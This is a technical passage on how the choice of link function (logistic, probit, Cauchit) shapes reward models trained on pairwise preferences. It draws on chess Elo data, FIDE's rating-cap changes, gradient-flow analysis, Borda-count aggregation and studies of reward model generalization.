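The case with 90 percent rates is the most informative of the four. The predictions barely differ for closer pairs, and upsets become too rare to measure well for more lopsided ones. The figures are optimistic because they assume the first two rates are known exactly. When a data set has only one judgment per pair, researchers have to pool evidence across many pairs, using reward gaps that the model estimates from the same judgments.

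Very heavy tails are easier to detect. Koenker and Yoon (2006) wrote *Parametric Links for Binary Choice Models* to correct the belief that all links are essentially indistinguishable. They simulated data from Student-t links with 1 (the Cauchit), 2 and 6 degrees of freedom. Their design included many wide gaps. With the Cauchit, about half of the observations had a true probability above 91 percent or below 9 percent.

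When the true link was the Cauchit (1 degree of freedom), a likelihood ratio test rejected 6 degrees of freedom in 93 percent of runs with 500 observations and in every run with 1,000. The test distinguished 1 degree of freedom from 2 in only about half of runs with 500 observations and 80 percent with 1,000. Koenker and Yoon found that links with more than about 6 degrees of freedom, including the closest matches to the logistic, were difficult to distinguish from the probit.

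Assuming the wrong tail also made fitted probabilities less accurate within the range of the data. With Cauchy errors and 500 observations, the probit's largest error in a fitted probability averaged 19 percentage points, against 5.5 for the Cauchit. In all of these runs, however, a known variable determined the gaps, while a reward model has to learn them from text.

### What chess results show

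Chess is the best-measured case of comparisons between players of very different strength. Strong players regularly meet much weaker ones, and both players' ratings come from their other games. The Elo rating system predicts a player's expected score from the difference between the two ratings. A win counts as 1 and a draw as one-half, so the expected score is not quite the probability of winning.

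Elo ratings use two versions of the curve. Elo's original model assumed that each player's performance was normally distributed with a standard deviation of 200 points, which makes the link a probit. The more familiar formula is logistic and gives a player who leads by 400 points odds of 10 to 1 in their favor.

The World Chess Federation (FIDE) uses a table that follows the normal curve. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) quotes the statistician Jeff Sonas, who gives the table's expected scores as 92, 96, 98 and 100 percent at leads of 400, 500, 600 and 750 points. The normal curve gives the same values after rounding, while the logistic formula gives 91, 95, 97 and 99 percent.

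In *The Elo rating system*, Sonas (2011) compared the table with 1.54 million games played between October 2007 and August 2010. Favorites scored less than expected throughout the middle of the range. Players with a 240-point lead were expected to score 80 percent but scored about 76 percent. Sonas concluded that the ratings were stretched, so that a 60-point lead reflected a true lead of only about 50. When he multiplied every rating gap by 5/6, the table matched the results very well.

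Sonas called the curve logistic, but his figures fit the normal curve at least as well. The next table applies his factor to the logistic and normal curves and adds a Cauchit curve. All three are scaled to give 75 percent at a lead of 229 points.

| Rating lead | Games | Observed score | Normal | Logistic | Cauchit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 3,180 | 76% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 75.7% |
| 400 | 836 | 88.2% | 88.1% | 87.2% | 83.4% |
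| 682 | 60 | 96.7% | 97.8% | 96.3% | 89.7% |
| 700 | 53 | 98.1% | 98.0% | 96.6% | 89.9% |

The last two rows contain too few games to separate the normal from the logistic curve. The Cauchit clearly underestimates how well favorites score, and its prediction is already almost 5 percentage points too low at a lead of 400 rating points. When Sonas grouped the games more coarsely, players with leads of 700 to 900 points typically scored between 98 and 100 percent.

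The choice of sample can change the apparent link. When Sonas kept only games in which both players had ratings of at least 2200, the results fell on a straight line. He had recommended a linear link in 2002 based on a similar sample, but he withdrew that conclusion in 2011, attributing it to having studied only the strongest players.

Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, tested the logistic formula on about 2.1 million games between human players rated 2000 or higher. Favorites again scored less than it predicted. At a rating lead of 417 points, the shortfall was large enough to cancel the advantage of playing White, which is worth about 4 percentage points. In nearly 100,000 games between chess engines, favorites instead scored more than predicted. Berg fitted a straight line to the prediction errors, which cannot show whether the formula has the wrong scale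 or the wrong shape at large rating leads. Still, the opposite results mean that one curve with one scale does not describe both humans and engines.

### How players could exploit the 400-point rule

For years FIDE treated any rating lead above 400 points as exactly 400 instead of using its own table for larger gaps, so no favorite's expected score could exceed 92 percent. Sonas warned in a 2011 article that players could exploit this rule. The limit had been 350 points until shortly before the article.

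After each game, a player's rating changes by

K × (actual score − expected score),

where K is 10 for top players. A win against a far weaker opponent therefore always earned at least 10 × (1 − 0.92) = 0.8 points. Normally the system corrects itself, because a higher rating raises the expected score until the gains stop. Beyond 400 points the rule switched this correction off. Anyone who scored above 92 percent against much weaker opponents could expect to keep gaining, however high their rating was already.

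The rule may also have distorted the data that Sonas used to study it. A reader commented below the article that players who beat weak opponents more than 92 percent of the time would gradually become overrated, which could explain some or all of the stretching.

In 2022 FIDE limited how often the rule could apply within one tournament, but it removed that limit from March 2024, according to ChessBase India's *The new FIDE Rating and Title Regulations*. In September 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, played in the Louisiana and Iowa state championships. *October 2025 FIDE Ratings* (2025) reports that he won all 11 of his rated games against opponents rated no higher than 2250 and gained nine points. This returned him to his peak rating of 2816.

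Nakamura's aim was to play the 40 games he needed to qualify for the Candidates Tournament, which selects the challenger for the world championship, not to gain rating points. But FIDE's chief executive, Emil Sutovsky, said at least five other players at this level had regularly entered events with strings of very low-rated opponents, according to *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025).

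On October 1, 2025, FIDE removed the cap for players rated 2650 and above, about 70 people. A 2650-rated player who meets a 1900-rated one now has an expected score of 100 percent. The higher-rated player gains no points for a win, loses 5 for a draw and loses 10 for a defeat.

The tail of the full table is probably wrong in the other direction. Friedel quotes Sonas's count of 199 games from January 2022 to April 2023 between players rated 2600 to 2799 and opponents below 2000. The favorites scored 96.5 percent, well above the cap's 92 percent but below the full table's 98 to 100 percent. At that rate, a favorite would score about 12.5 points in 13 games. That score would have gained the favorite 5 rating points under the old rule, where the expected score was 12, but would lose 5 under the new rule, where it is 13.

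The same results can therefore raise the rating of a player just below 2650 and lower that of a player just above it. Sonas suggested that a cap at 500 or 600 points would probably have matched reality better. The grandmaster David Howell called the change short-sighted and proposed a minimum average opponent rating for Candidates qualification instead. Soon afterward Nakamura scored 5.5 out of 6 at an event in Canada but lost 3.4 rating points (*Keymer Storms To No. 4, Gukesh Back in Top 10*, 2025). In July 2026 FIDE also abolished the rating-based qualification place, starting with the 2028 Candidates (Le360, *World chess body FIDE overhauls World Cup, Candidates qualification*, 2026).

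The cap's error in the tail was only a few percentage points per game, but it added up because it always went in the same direction and players could choose to play many such games. A lapse rate in a reward model has a similar weakness if it sets the ceiling on predicted probabilities too low, because nothing in the judgments then stops the reward gap from growing.

The analogy is limited because chess ratings change after every game and players choose many of their opponents, while developers usually fit a reward model to a fixed set of comparisons. The policy is then trained to produce responses that already score highly, not to raise a response's reward by winning more comparisons. An overrated chess player loses points in later games against equals, which partly corrects the rating, but an overrated response is corrected only if developers collect new judgments of it.

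### Judges who differ in care

The chess results are evidence against very heavy tails in chess, but preference data sets pool many people's answers, and some people are more careful than others. If a judge's errors are normal with standard deviation σ, that judge prefers the better response with probability Φ(u/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and u is the reward gap. The pooled link is the average of these curves over all judges, which statisticians call a scale mixture.

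Suppose 80 percent of judgments come from careful judges with σ = 1 and 20 percent from careless ones with σ = 5. At a gap of 3, the careful judges pick the worse response about 0.13 percent of the time and the careless ones 27 percent, for a pooled rate of 5.6 percent. At a gap of 6, the pooled rate is still 2.3 percent, almost entirely because of the careless judges. A single probit curve scaled to match the pooled rate at a gap of 3 would predict 0.07 percent at a gap of 6.

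The shape of the pooled link depends on how noise levels vary. If 1/σ² follows a suitable gamma distribution, the mixture is exactly a Student-t link, a fact that Koenker and Yoon use in their Bayesian estimation. Zorn notes that another mixing distribution gives the logistic link, as Andrews and Mallows showed in 1974. Pooled data from judges who each follow the Thurstone model could therefore follow the Bradley-Terry model.

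Very heavy tails require extreme differences in how noisy judges are. For normal errors to average to the Cauchit, about 5 percent of judgments must have more than ten times the median noise level. For the near-logistic Student-t link with 8 degrees of freedom, the share is less than one in ten million. If there is a limit to how noisy judges can be, the tail eventually becomes normal. If a fixed share of judges has infinite noise, those judges answer at random and produce a lapse rate.

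A small set of human preferences gives a rough check of which link fits. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) analyzes the choices of 303 Vienna students who compared six European universities as places to study abroad. The most lopsided pair was London and Stockholm. Among students who preferred one of the two, 250 (88.0 percent) chose London and 34 chose Stockholm.

Each of the other four universities allows an indirect comparison of London with Stockholm. Chaining the observed rates through each university and averaging the results predicts 84.9 percent under the logistic link, 85.6 percent under the probit and 81.7 percent under the Cauchit. The directly observed rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the data give some evidence against the Cauchit but do not distinguish between the other two. Even this pair is only moderately lopsided, and the results are not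 independent because the same students judged every pair.

### Judges who disagree about what is better

A scale mixture assumes that judges share the same rewards and differ only in noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether even a single language model behaves as if it had one set of rewards. They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair in four sets of 50 items. Two sets had factual answers (the populations of US cities and the half-lives of isotopes). For the other two, the models judged which joke was funnier and which person a runaway car should hit. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and under four wordings, and took repeated samples.

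If a single set of rewards explains the choices, and A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever is more frequent. Chawla and colleagues measured how far the choices violated this rule and compared the result with simulations from a flexible model that assumed no particular link. The violations were too large for chance in nearly all combinations of model and task, and they remained when the researchers held wording and order fixed.

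In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete. A cycle like this rules out a single ranking, though other violations of the rule may not, because a single ranking can also produce them when some items are noisier than others.

The researchers then fitted a mixture of up to five sets of rewards. Each set used the logistic link with a lapse rate, because models sometimes decline to choose and pick at random. The researchers held out all comparisons for a fifth of the pairs at a time and measured the squared error of the predicted rates. In most cases, the mixture matched or beat both a standard Bradley-Terry model and one with random answers added. The gains were largest on half-lives and the car dilemmas, and small or absent on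 populations and jokes.

Chawla and colleagues attribute the small gains to those two tasks having almost a single ordering. Their estimates don't fully support this, since the number of components is clearly above one for four of the seven models on populations and for five on jokes. All the fitted models also use the logistic link, so the comparison cannot show whether a different tail would have predicted better.

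People disagree in the same way. In human answers to the car dilemmas, the largest component accounted for 59 percent and tended to protect children and pregnant women. Another, with 26 percent, protected doctors and executives at the expense of those groups. Such disagreement also keeps pooled preference rates below 100 percent, even if every judge is careful, so a heavy-tailed link or a lapse rate fitted to these data could reflect that disagreement.

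## How training on single labels sets the size and direction of rewards

Preference data sets usually record one judgment per pair, so they don't contain a preference rate that an inverse link could convert into a reward gap. The label gives only the sign of the gap, while the gap's size depends on the shape of the loss −log g(u), the length of training and any penalty on large rewards.

### How far one label widens a gap

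Take one pair that the model already ranks correctly, and suppose training acts on its gap u alone. Gradient descent widens the gap at a speed equal to the downward slope of the loss, g′(u)/g(u), which can be called the pull of the label. If the training steps are very small, the gap follows a differential equation known as gradient flow:

du/dt = g′(u)/g(u),

where t is the number of steps multiplied by their size. Each link has its own solution, starting from a gap of zero:

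- **Logistic.** The pull is 1/(1 + exp(u)). Integrating gives u + exp(u) = t + 1, so for large t the gap is about log t.
- **Probit.** The pull is close to exp(−u²/2)/√(2π) once the gap is large. Reaching a gap of u then takes a time of about √(2π) · exp(u²/2)/u, so u grows roughly as √(2 log t).
- **Cauchit.** The pull is close to 1/(πu²). Integrating u² du = dt/π gives u³/3 = t/π, so u is about (3t/π)^(1/3).

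The table gives the exact solutions, which the approximate formulas match to within 3 percent. The last two columns show how often the losing response would win under the model.

| Link | Gap at t = 1,000 | Gap at t = 1,000,000 | Predicted upsets at t = 1,000 | Predicted upsets at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 6.90 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Probit | 3.80 | 5.39 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 29 million |
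| Cauchit | 9.91 | 98.6 | 1 in 31 | 1 in 310 |

Training a thousand times longer doubles the logistic gap, adds about 40 percent to the probit gap and makes the Cauchit gap ten times larger. This growth reflects no new information about the judge. The label is the same whether 51 or 99 percent of people would have agreed with it, and a single judgment can't justify predicting that the preferred response would lose only one time in a thousand, let alone one in 29 million.

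In a real reward model, the parameters affect many pairs at once, so other comparisons can limit a gap or widen it further. The value of t also depends on more than the number of training steps. When only the final linear layer is trained, the speed at which a gap grows is also multiplied by the squared length of the difference between the two responses' feature vectors, so gaps grow faster for pairs whose features differ more. Developers who train for a single pass may stop while most gaps are still small, in which case the tail of the link has had little effect.

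Adding a penalty of (λ/2)u² to the training loss stops the growth, and the gap settles where the pull equals λu. With λ = 0.01, the gap is 3.4 for the logistic link, 2.4 for the probit and 3.2 for the Cauchit. With λ = 0.0001, the gaps are 7.2, 3.7 and 14.8. The Cauchit gap is therefore the most sensitive to λ, which developers often choose for other reasons, such as stable training.

Some losses stop widening the gap once it reaches a set size. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) groups several preference-training methods into one family, distinguished by the loss they apply to the gap, u. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − u), has no effect on the gap beyond 1, and the squared loss, (u − 1)², pulls the gap back if it goes past 1. Neither loss is the negative logarithm of a link, so stopping at 1 is a training choice, not an assumption about how often judges err.

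### The pull of a wrong label

Suppose the rest of the data has led the model to rank A above B by a gap of v, but a careless annotator marks A as the loser. The wrong label pulls against that ranking with a strength of g′(v)/(1 − g(v)). The next table gives this pull for each link in its standard form, and for a logistic link with the 10 percent lapse rate that Christiano and colleagues used.

| Gap v against the label | Logistic | Probit | Cauchit | Logistic with lapses |
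|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.53 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 2.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 5.19 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 10.10 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

The logistic pull never exceeds 1. The probit pull grows in proportion to the gap v, because normal errors make a label that contradicts a large gap almost impossible, so the model has to change a lot to fit one. The Cauchit pull peaks at 0.72 when v is about 0.43, then falls roughly as 1/v.

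Correctly labeled pairs counteract the change, but their pull weakens as the gap grows. When all pairs have a gap of 5, one wrong label pulls as hard as 15 correct ones under the Cauchit link, 148 under the logistic and 3.5 million under the probit. These ratios are the odds each link assigns to the better response.

This is the main argument for using heavy-tailed link functions to protect against label errors. A developer who expects a few wrong labels on lopsided pairs has good reason to avoid the probit and some reason to prefer the Cauchit to the logistic.

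The loss treats a bad label and a bad model the same way, so the Cauchit pull is just as weak when the label is right and the model ranks the pair badly. If the gap starts at 10 in the wrong direction, gradient flow on that pair alone takes 3 units of time to bring it to zero under the probit, 11 under the logistic link and 52 under the Cauchit. With the 10 percent lapse rate it takes about 1,200, so a model that starts out badly wrong about a pair may never learn from its label.

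A fading pull also makes the loss non-convex, so training can settle on different rewards depending on where it starts. Suppose response X is labeled better than A, whose reward is fixed at 10, and worse than B, whose reward is fixed at 0. The logistic and probit losses each have a single minimum, at a reward of 5 for X. The Cauchit loss has two, near −1.9 and 11.9. At each of these, X's reward fits one label and contradicts the other, which has little pull there.

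Protection against wrong labels doesn't require a heavy-tailed link. The lapse model's pull on a wrong label fades faster than the Cauchit's, but its pull on a correct label shrinks exponentially, like the ordinary logistic's. Tang and colleagues also list the Savage loss, 1/(1 + exp(u))², which earlier work found robust to outliers and which behaves similarly on both wrong and correct labels. The pull on correct labels matters because it affects which features of a response earn reward.

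### Which features earn the reward

A flexible model can often rank every training pair as labeled, including the mislabeled ones. When the data is separable in this way, all the reward gaps keep growing, as they do for a single unanimous pair. In a linear model, where the reward is a weighted sum of features, only the direction of the weights, meaning their sizes relative to one another, remains to be determined.

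Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out this direction for the logistic loss and others with an exponential tail. Let x be the winner's features minus the loser's, so that a pair's gap is w · x for weights w. Gradient descent then gives

w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder that grows much more slowly,

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every pair a gap of at least 1. This is the maximum-margin direction. Among all weight vectors of a given length, it makes the smallest gap in the data as large as possible.

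This happens because, in the tail, where every gap u is large, each pair's pull is close to exp(−u). A pair with a slightly smaller gap therefore pulls far harder than the others, so the pairs with the smallest gaps end up determining the direction alone. Repeating an easy comparison doesn't change that direction. Soudry and colleagues prove this for models without an intercept, and the result applies here because adding a constant to the reward doesn't affect comparisons.

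Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) showed in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, under some technical conditions, other losses lead to the same direction whenever the pull on correct labels shrinks faster than every power of the gap. The logistic and probit losses meet this condition, and the result extends to linear networks with several layers. If the pull shrinks only as a power of the gap, as it does for the Cauchit loss, the easier pairs never become negligible and the weights can settle in a different direction.

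The paper illustrates this with two data points, one of which has a feature twice as large as the other's. The maximum-margin weights have a ratio of 2, but a loss that falls as 1/u gives a ratio of 1.26, the cube root of 2.

#### A case with 99 comparisons against one

Uneven data make the difference larger. Suppose 99 comparisons pair responses that differ only by one unit of feature 1, and one comparison pairs responses that differ only by one unit of feature 2. Annotators always prefer the response with more of the feature. Feature 1 might be polish and feature 2 factual accuracy, if annotators rarely see two answers that differ only in accuracy.

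The two weights don't interact, so under gradient flow on the total loss, the second weight follows the single-pair solution above and the first follows the same curve 99 times faster. For the logistic link, the ratio of the first weight to the second is about log(99t)/log t, which tends to 1. For the Cauchit, the cube of each weight is proportional to its number of comparisons, so the ratio tends to the cube root of 99, or about 4.6.

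| Link | Weight ratio at t = 1,000 | At t = 1,000,000 | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Probit | 1.29 | 1.15 | 1 |
| Cauchit | 4.61 | 4.62 | 4.63 |

These ratios are enough to reverse a choice between two new responses, even though all three models rank the 100 training pairs perfectly. Suppose one response has two more units of accuracy and the other has one more unit of polish. At t = 1,000, the logistic link gives the more accurate response a 91 percent chance of winning, and the probit gives it more than 99 percent. The Cauchit gives the more polished response a 99 percent chance.

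The Cauchit is not obviously wrong here, because 99 unanimous judgments are much better evidence of a strong preference than one is. If the first true rate were below 97 percent, 99 wins in a row would happen less than one time in 20, while a single win is almost no evidence about the second rate. In the limit, the logistic and probit links give that one label as much influence as the other 99 together, which would be a serious problem if the label were a mistake. But the imbalance may only reflect which responses happened to be sampled, in which case the lasting preference for polish that the Cauchit produces is an accident of data collection.

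Convergence to the limit is also very slow, and the logistic ratio falls to 1.1 only when t is about 10^20. Soudry and colleagues prove that the direction's distance from its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, so halving that distance requires squaring the training time. The loss falls much faster, in proportion to 1/t. Nacson and colleagues prove that, with a fixed step size, no tail in the family they study converges at a faster order. The probit gets closer sooner in the table because it has a better constant, as they also find for a light-tailed loss in one of their examples.

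Because the ratio approaches its limit so slowly, exponential and polynomial tails differ less in practice than in the theorems. For a Student-t link with k degrees of freedom, the limiting ratio is 99 to the power 1/(k + 2). With 8 degrees of freedom, which closely matches the logistic link, this gives 1.58. The logistic ratio is still near 1.6 when t is a few thousand, so two links with different limits can produce similar weights in any training run of practical length.

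Weight penalties produce a similar contrast. According to Soudry and colleagues, earlier work by Rosset and others found that logistic-type losses reach the maximum-margin direction as the penalty shrinks to zero. In the 99-to-1 example, a small penalty on the squared weights with the Cauchit again gives a ratio close to the cube root of 99. With the logistic link and λ = 0.0001, the ratio is 1.57.

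Soudry and colleagues also warn that adaptive optimizers such as Adam, a standard choice for training language models, change the direction that training favors. The maximum-margin result is therefore a guide to how tails affect training, but it doesn't predict the weights of a particular reward model.

Disagreement in the labels changes the example more than any of these details. If 9 of the 99 comparisons go the other way, the first weight stops growing, because a finite gap best fits 90 wins and 9 losses. With the logistic link, it stops at log 10, or 2.3, while the weight on accuracy, which has one label and no disagreement, reaches 6.9 at t = 1,000 and keeps rising. The order of the two weights also reverses with the other two links. In a model without penalties, a feature that annotators judged once can get more reward than one they judged 99 times and mostly agreed on.

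### What the logistic fit recovers when raters differ

Annotators can want different things, and the data rarely record who gave which label. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the labels but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions the annotator followed or a lapse of attention. They prove that logistic training combines the conflicting labels in the same way as a voting rule called the Borda count.

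The Borda count of a response is its average probability of beating a response drawn at random from the same set. The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, pairs are drawn uniformly and each response's reward can take any value. Under those conditions, the fitted rewards rank the responses by their Borda counts.

The proof uses a special property of the logistic link. For a pair with preference rate p, the total pull of its labels is p − g(u), the actual rate minus the predicted one. At the minimum of the loss, these differences add up to zero for each response, so each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Predicted wins rise with reward, so a response with more actual wins must have a higher reward.

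Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three options. For 60 percent of raters, option a is worth 10, and for the rest it is worth 0. For 90 percent of raters, option b is worth 3, and for the rest it is worth 1. Option c is worth 2 to everyone. Option a has the highest average value at 6, followed by b at 2.8 and c at 2. Majority votes give the same order, since 60 percent of raters prefer a to b, 60 percent prefer a to c, and 90 percent prefer b to c. But b has the highest Borda count, at 0.60 compared with 0.57 for a and 0.33 for c, so logistic training ranks b first.

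For other links, each difference p − g is multiplied by g′/(g(1 − g)), which equals 1 only for the standard logistic, so win totals no longer determine the order of the rewards. Fitting the Cauchit to the three rates in the example gives a and b the same reward, because comparisons with c, where the gaps are larger, get only two-thirds the weight of the comparison between a and b. If b's win rate against c falls from 90 to 85 percent, b still has the highest Borda count and ranks first under the logistic and probit links, but a ranks first under the Cauchit.

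Changing the link can therefore change whose preferences prevail, even with unlimited data, but it can't recover the average value of each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can recover this average in general from comparisons alone. Suppose half of the raters value an option at 3 and half at −1, so its average is 1. If the values are instead 1 and −3, the average is −1, but in both cases the option wins half the time against one worth 0 to everyone. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that the average can't be recovered when each user gives only one comparison.

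Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the logistic fit ranks responses by average value if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response, under a mild condition on the noise. This ranking can fail when some responses divide people more than others.

They checked the theorem on simulated options numbered from 0 to 1. Each option's value equaled its number up to 0.8. Above 0.8, the value was equally likely to be twice the number or zero, so the average value still rose smoothly. The Borda count, however, dropped from about 0.90 to 0.45 at 0.8, and the learned rewards followed it closely.

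They also trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a data set from Anthropic in which raters judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25 percent of the time. The rate was 52 percent with helpfulness labels alone and 4 percent with harmlessness labels alone. This is good evidence that mixing unrecorded criteria affects which answers a reward model scores higher. The experiment doesn't test the Borda ordering or any other link.

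#### When uneven sampling breaks the ordering

Real data seldom meet the theorem's conditions. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out that sparse comparisons and parameters shared across prompts and responses make the voting rule harder to discern. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) restates the theorem for leaderboards that rank language models by users' votes, and warns that it may fail if some pairs of models are compared more often than others.

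This can easily happen in the three-option example. Suppose raters compare b with c half as often as they make each of the other two comparisons. The logistic fit then gives a and b the same reward. If raters compare b with c even less often, a ranks first. The preference rates and Borda counts stay the same, but b's large advantage over c has less weight in the fit.

In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often the ordering fails in a simulated task. A language model predicted what would happen when a robot pushed a cube by assigning probabilities to 12 possible events. A judge then saw two of the candidate events and picked the one closer to what had happened. Each event's reward was the logarithm of its probability. The actual outcome was the hidden context, since it determined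 the label but wasn't part of the model's input.

Shi and colleagues drew 80 percent of the candidates from the model's own predictions and the rest uniformly, so likely events appeared much more often. They calculated the rewards that minimize the logistic loss under this sampling. In 107 of 153 test conditions, the order of those rewards differed from the Borda count. Preference data for language models often have a similar imbalance, because annotators usually compare responses from a model that produces some kinds of answer far more often than others.

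The sizes of the rewards were misleading as well. At the calculated optimum, an average of 38 percent of the probability fell on events that never occurred in that condition, because an event that never happens can still be closer to the truth than its rival. Uniform sampling didn't fix this problem, since it gave nearly the same figure. Training on 64 comparisons per condition raised the model's probability on such events from 0.8 percent to 39 percent in one run and 43 percent in another. The shift remained with 1,024 comparisons per condition.

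A loss that used the judge's actual decision rule kept the figure below 1 percent with the same 64 comparisons per condition. The distortion in this study therefore came from the assumption about how the judge decides, not a shortage of labels. The study covers only one small model and one artificial judge whose rule the researchers knew exactly, which is never the case with human annotators.

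## How learned rewards extend to responses unlike the labeled ones

The reward for an unfamiliar response depends on the features the network extracts from it and the weight training gave them. The link function affects the weights directly and the features less directly.

Most reward models compute w · h, where h is the network's hidden state at the last token of the response and w is the weight vector of the final linear layer. Suppose developers freeze the network and train only w. Each gradient step on a pair adds a multiple of d, the winner's hidden state minus the loser's, so after training on n pairs

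w = w₀ + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₙdₙ,

where w₀ is the starting value. The network fixes the directions d. The link sets the coefficients c, because each c adds up the pull that its pair exerted during training.

Changing the link therefore changes the relative weights on the directions in which the labeled pairs differed. In the earlier example of polish and accuracy, how much accuracy earns the same reward as one unit of polish depends on the link. But if no labeled pair differed in whether the answer cites sources, and citing sources has its own direction in the hidden state, the weight on that direction stays at its random starting value under every link.

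That starting value can affect the reward. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual practice of drawing each initial weight from a normal distribution with variance 1/(H + 1), where H is the number of entries in the hidden state. With H = 2,048, a response that moves the hidden state 30 units in an unused direction changes the reward by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.66. Under the logistic link, a reward gap of that size raises the predicted preference for the higher-reward response from 50 to 66 percent.

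In practice, developers usually train the whole network, which also changes the features. Hong and colleagues found that the length of w stayed close to its initial value of 1, while the distance between the winner's and loser's hidden states grew throughout training. They conclude that reward gaps grow mainly because the hidden states move apart.

The network's initial weights also affect the learned rewards. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examines reward models trained from different base models with identical data and hyperparameters. It compares the scores they give to every token in the vocabulary as a response. The values the reward models favored differed systematically with the base model, and neither the labels nor the link can explain these differences.

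### Linear extrapolation and transformers

The clearest theory of extrapolation concerns ReLU networks, which alternate linear layers with the function max(0, x). Their output is made of finitely many linear pieces, so along any straight line its slope eventually becomes constant.

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) showed that a network's predictions become nearly linear soon after the training data ends. The proof covers infinitely wide two-layer networks trained with a squared loss. Along any direction from the origin, the slope approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the distance. In experiments with other depths and widths, a straight line explained more than 99 percent of the variation in predictions outside the training range.

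These networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They could extrapolate linear functions only when the training data covered enough directions. Xu and colleagues connect this to spurious correlations. If camels appear only in deserts in the training data, some combinations of features are missing, and the network may extrapolate wrongly to them.

For a ReLU reward model, the link could change the slope of the reward far from the data but not its straight-line shape. Suppose length is an input, and the reward rises by 0.5 per 100 words at the edge of the labeled data. If that slope continues, a 5,000-word answer scores 22 points more than a 600-word one. A different link might make the slope 0.3 or 2, but the reward would keep rising. The theorem covers only a squared loss, not preference losses, but the argument that a ReLU network has finitely many linear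 pieces holds for any loss.

Many transformers, the networks behind language models, use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, warn that the theorem does not automatically extend to these functions. They measured a network with the smooth GELU function and found that its predictions diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens on the other.

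Normalization makes a bigger difference. Transformers contain layers that rescale the hidden state to a standard size. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one such layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network bounded, however far the input is from the data. Without one, some training sets make the output grow without limit as the input moves away from the data. In the paper's tests, small networks without normalization continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those with it soon leveled off.

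Unlimited linear growth therefore describes a transformer poorly. But the guarantee of Ziomek and colleagues does not fully apply to reward models, because it assumes a squared loss and its bound grows with the largest target value in the training data. Preference data has no target values, and on separable data the logistic loss always falls as the reward gaps widen.

Llama and Qwen models normalize the last hidden state before the reward layer, which gives a cruder bound on the reward. In the plots of Hong and colleagues, the hidden states of a Qwen2.5-3B reward model have lengths of around 180. With the length of w near 1, every reward must lie between about −180 and 180. This bound is too loose to be useful, since under the logistic link a reward gap of 20 already implies that the lower-reward response is preferred in fewer than one in 400 million comparisons.

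Distance from the data also means something different for text, because an unfamiliar response is a new combination of familiar tokens rather than a larger version of a known input. For transformers, the result for ReLU networks only illustrates how architecture can determine the shape of the reward where there are no labels.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar responses

Experiments on language models usually measure accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward. Accuracy depends only on the sign of each reward gap, so it provides little information about the size of the gaps, which is where links differ most. It does show how much generalization can vary under the same link.

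The best-studied comparison is between explicit reward models, which have a linear reward layer, and the implicit rewards of policies trained with DPO. The implicit reward of a response is

β × log(policy probability / reference probability),

where β is a constant. Developers can fit both kinds to the same data with the same logistic loss.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models on three preference data sets, using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On held-out pairs from the same data set, the explicit model was more accurate in 52 percent of experiments, about what chance would give. On pairs from other data sets, both kinds lost accuracy, and the explicit model was more accurate more than 90 percent of the time. The implicit reward's accuracy was lower by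 3 percent on average and 7 percent at most.

They also tested new prompts and new responses separately. For new prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. For new responses, they kept the same source of prompts but had a different model write the responses. The explicit model did better in both cases. After two further rounds of DPO on newly scored responses, the policy's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1 to 13.9 percent with explicit rewards and to 11.1 percent with implicit ones.

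A newer study, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), found a more mixed pattern. The researchers trained implicit and explicit reward models on the UltraFeedback data set, using six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Implicit rewards were less robust than explicit ones when the researchers paraphrased the responses or translated them into another language. In the new domains of math and code, implicit rewards did as well as explicit ones or better.

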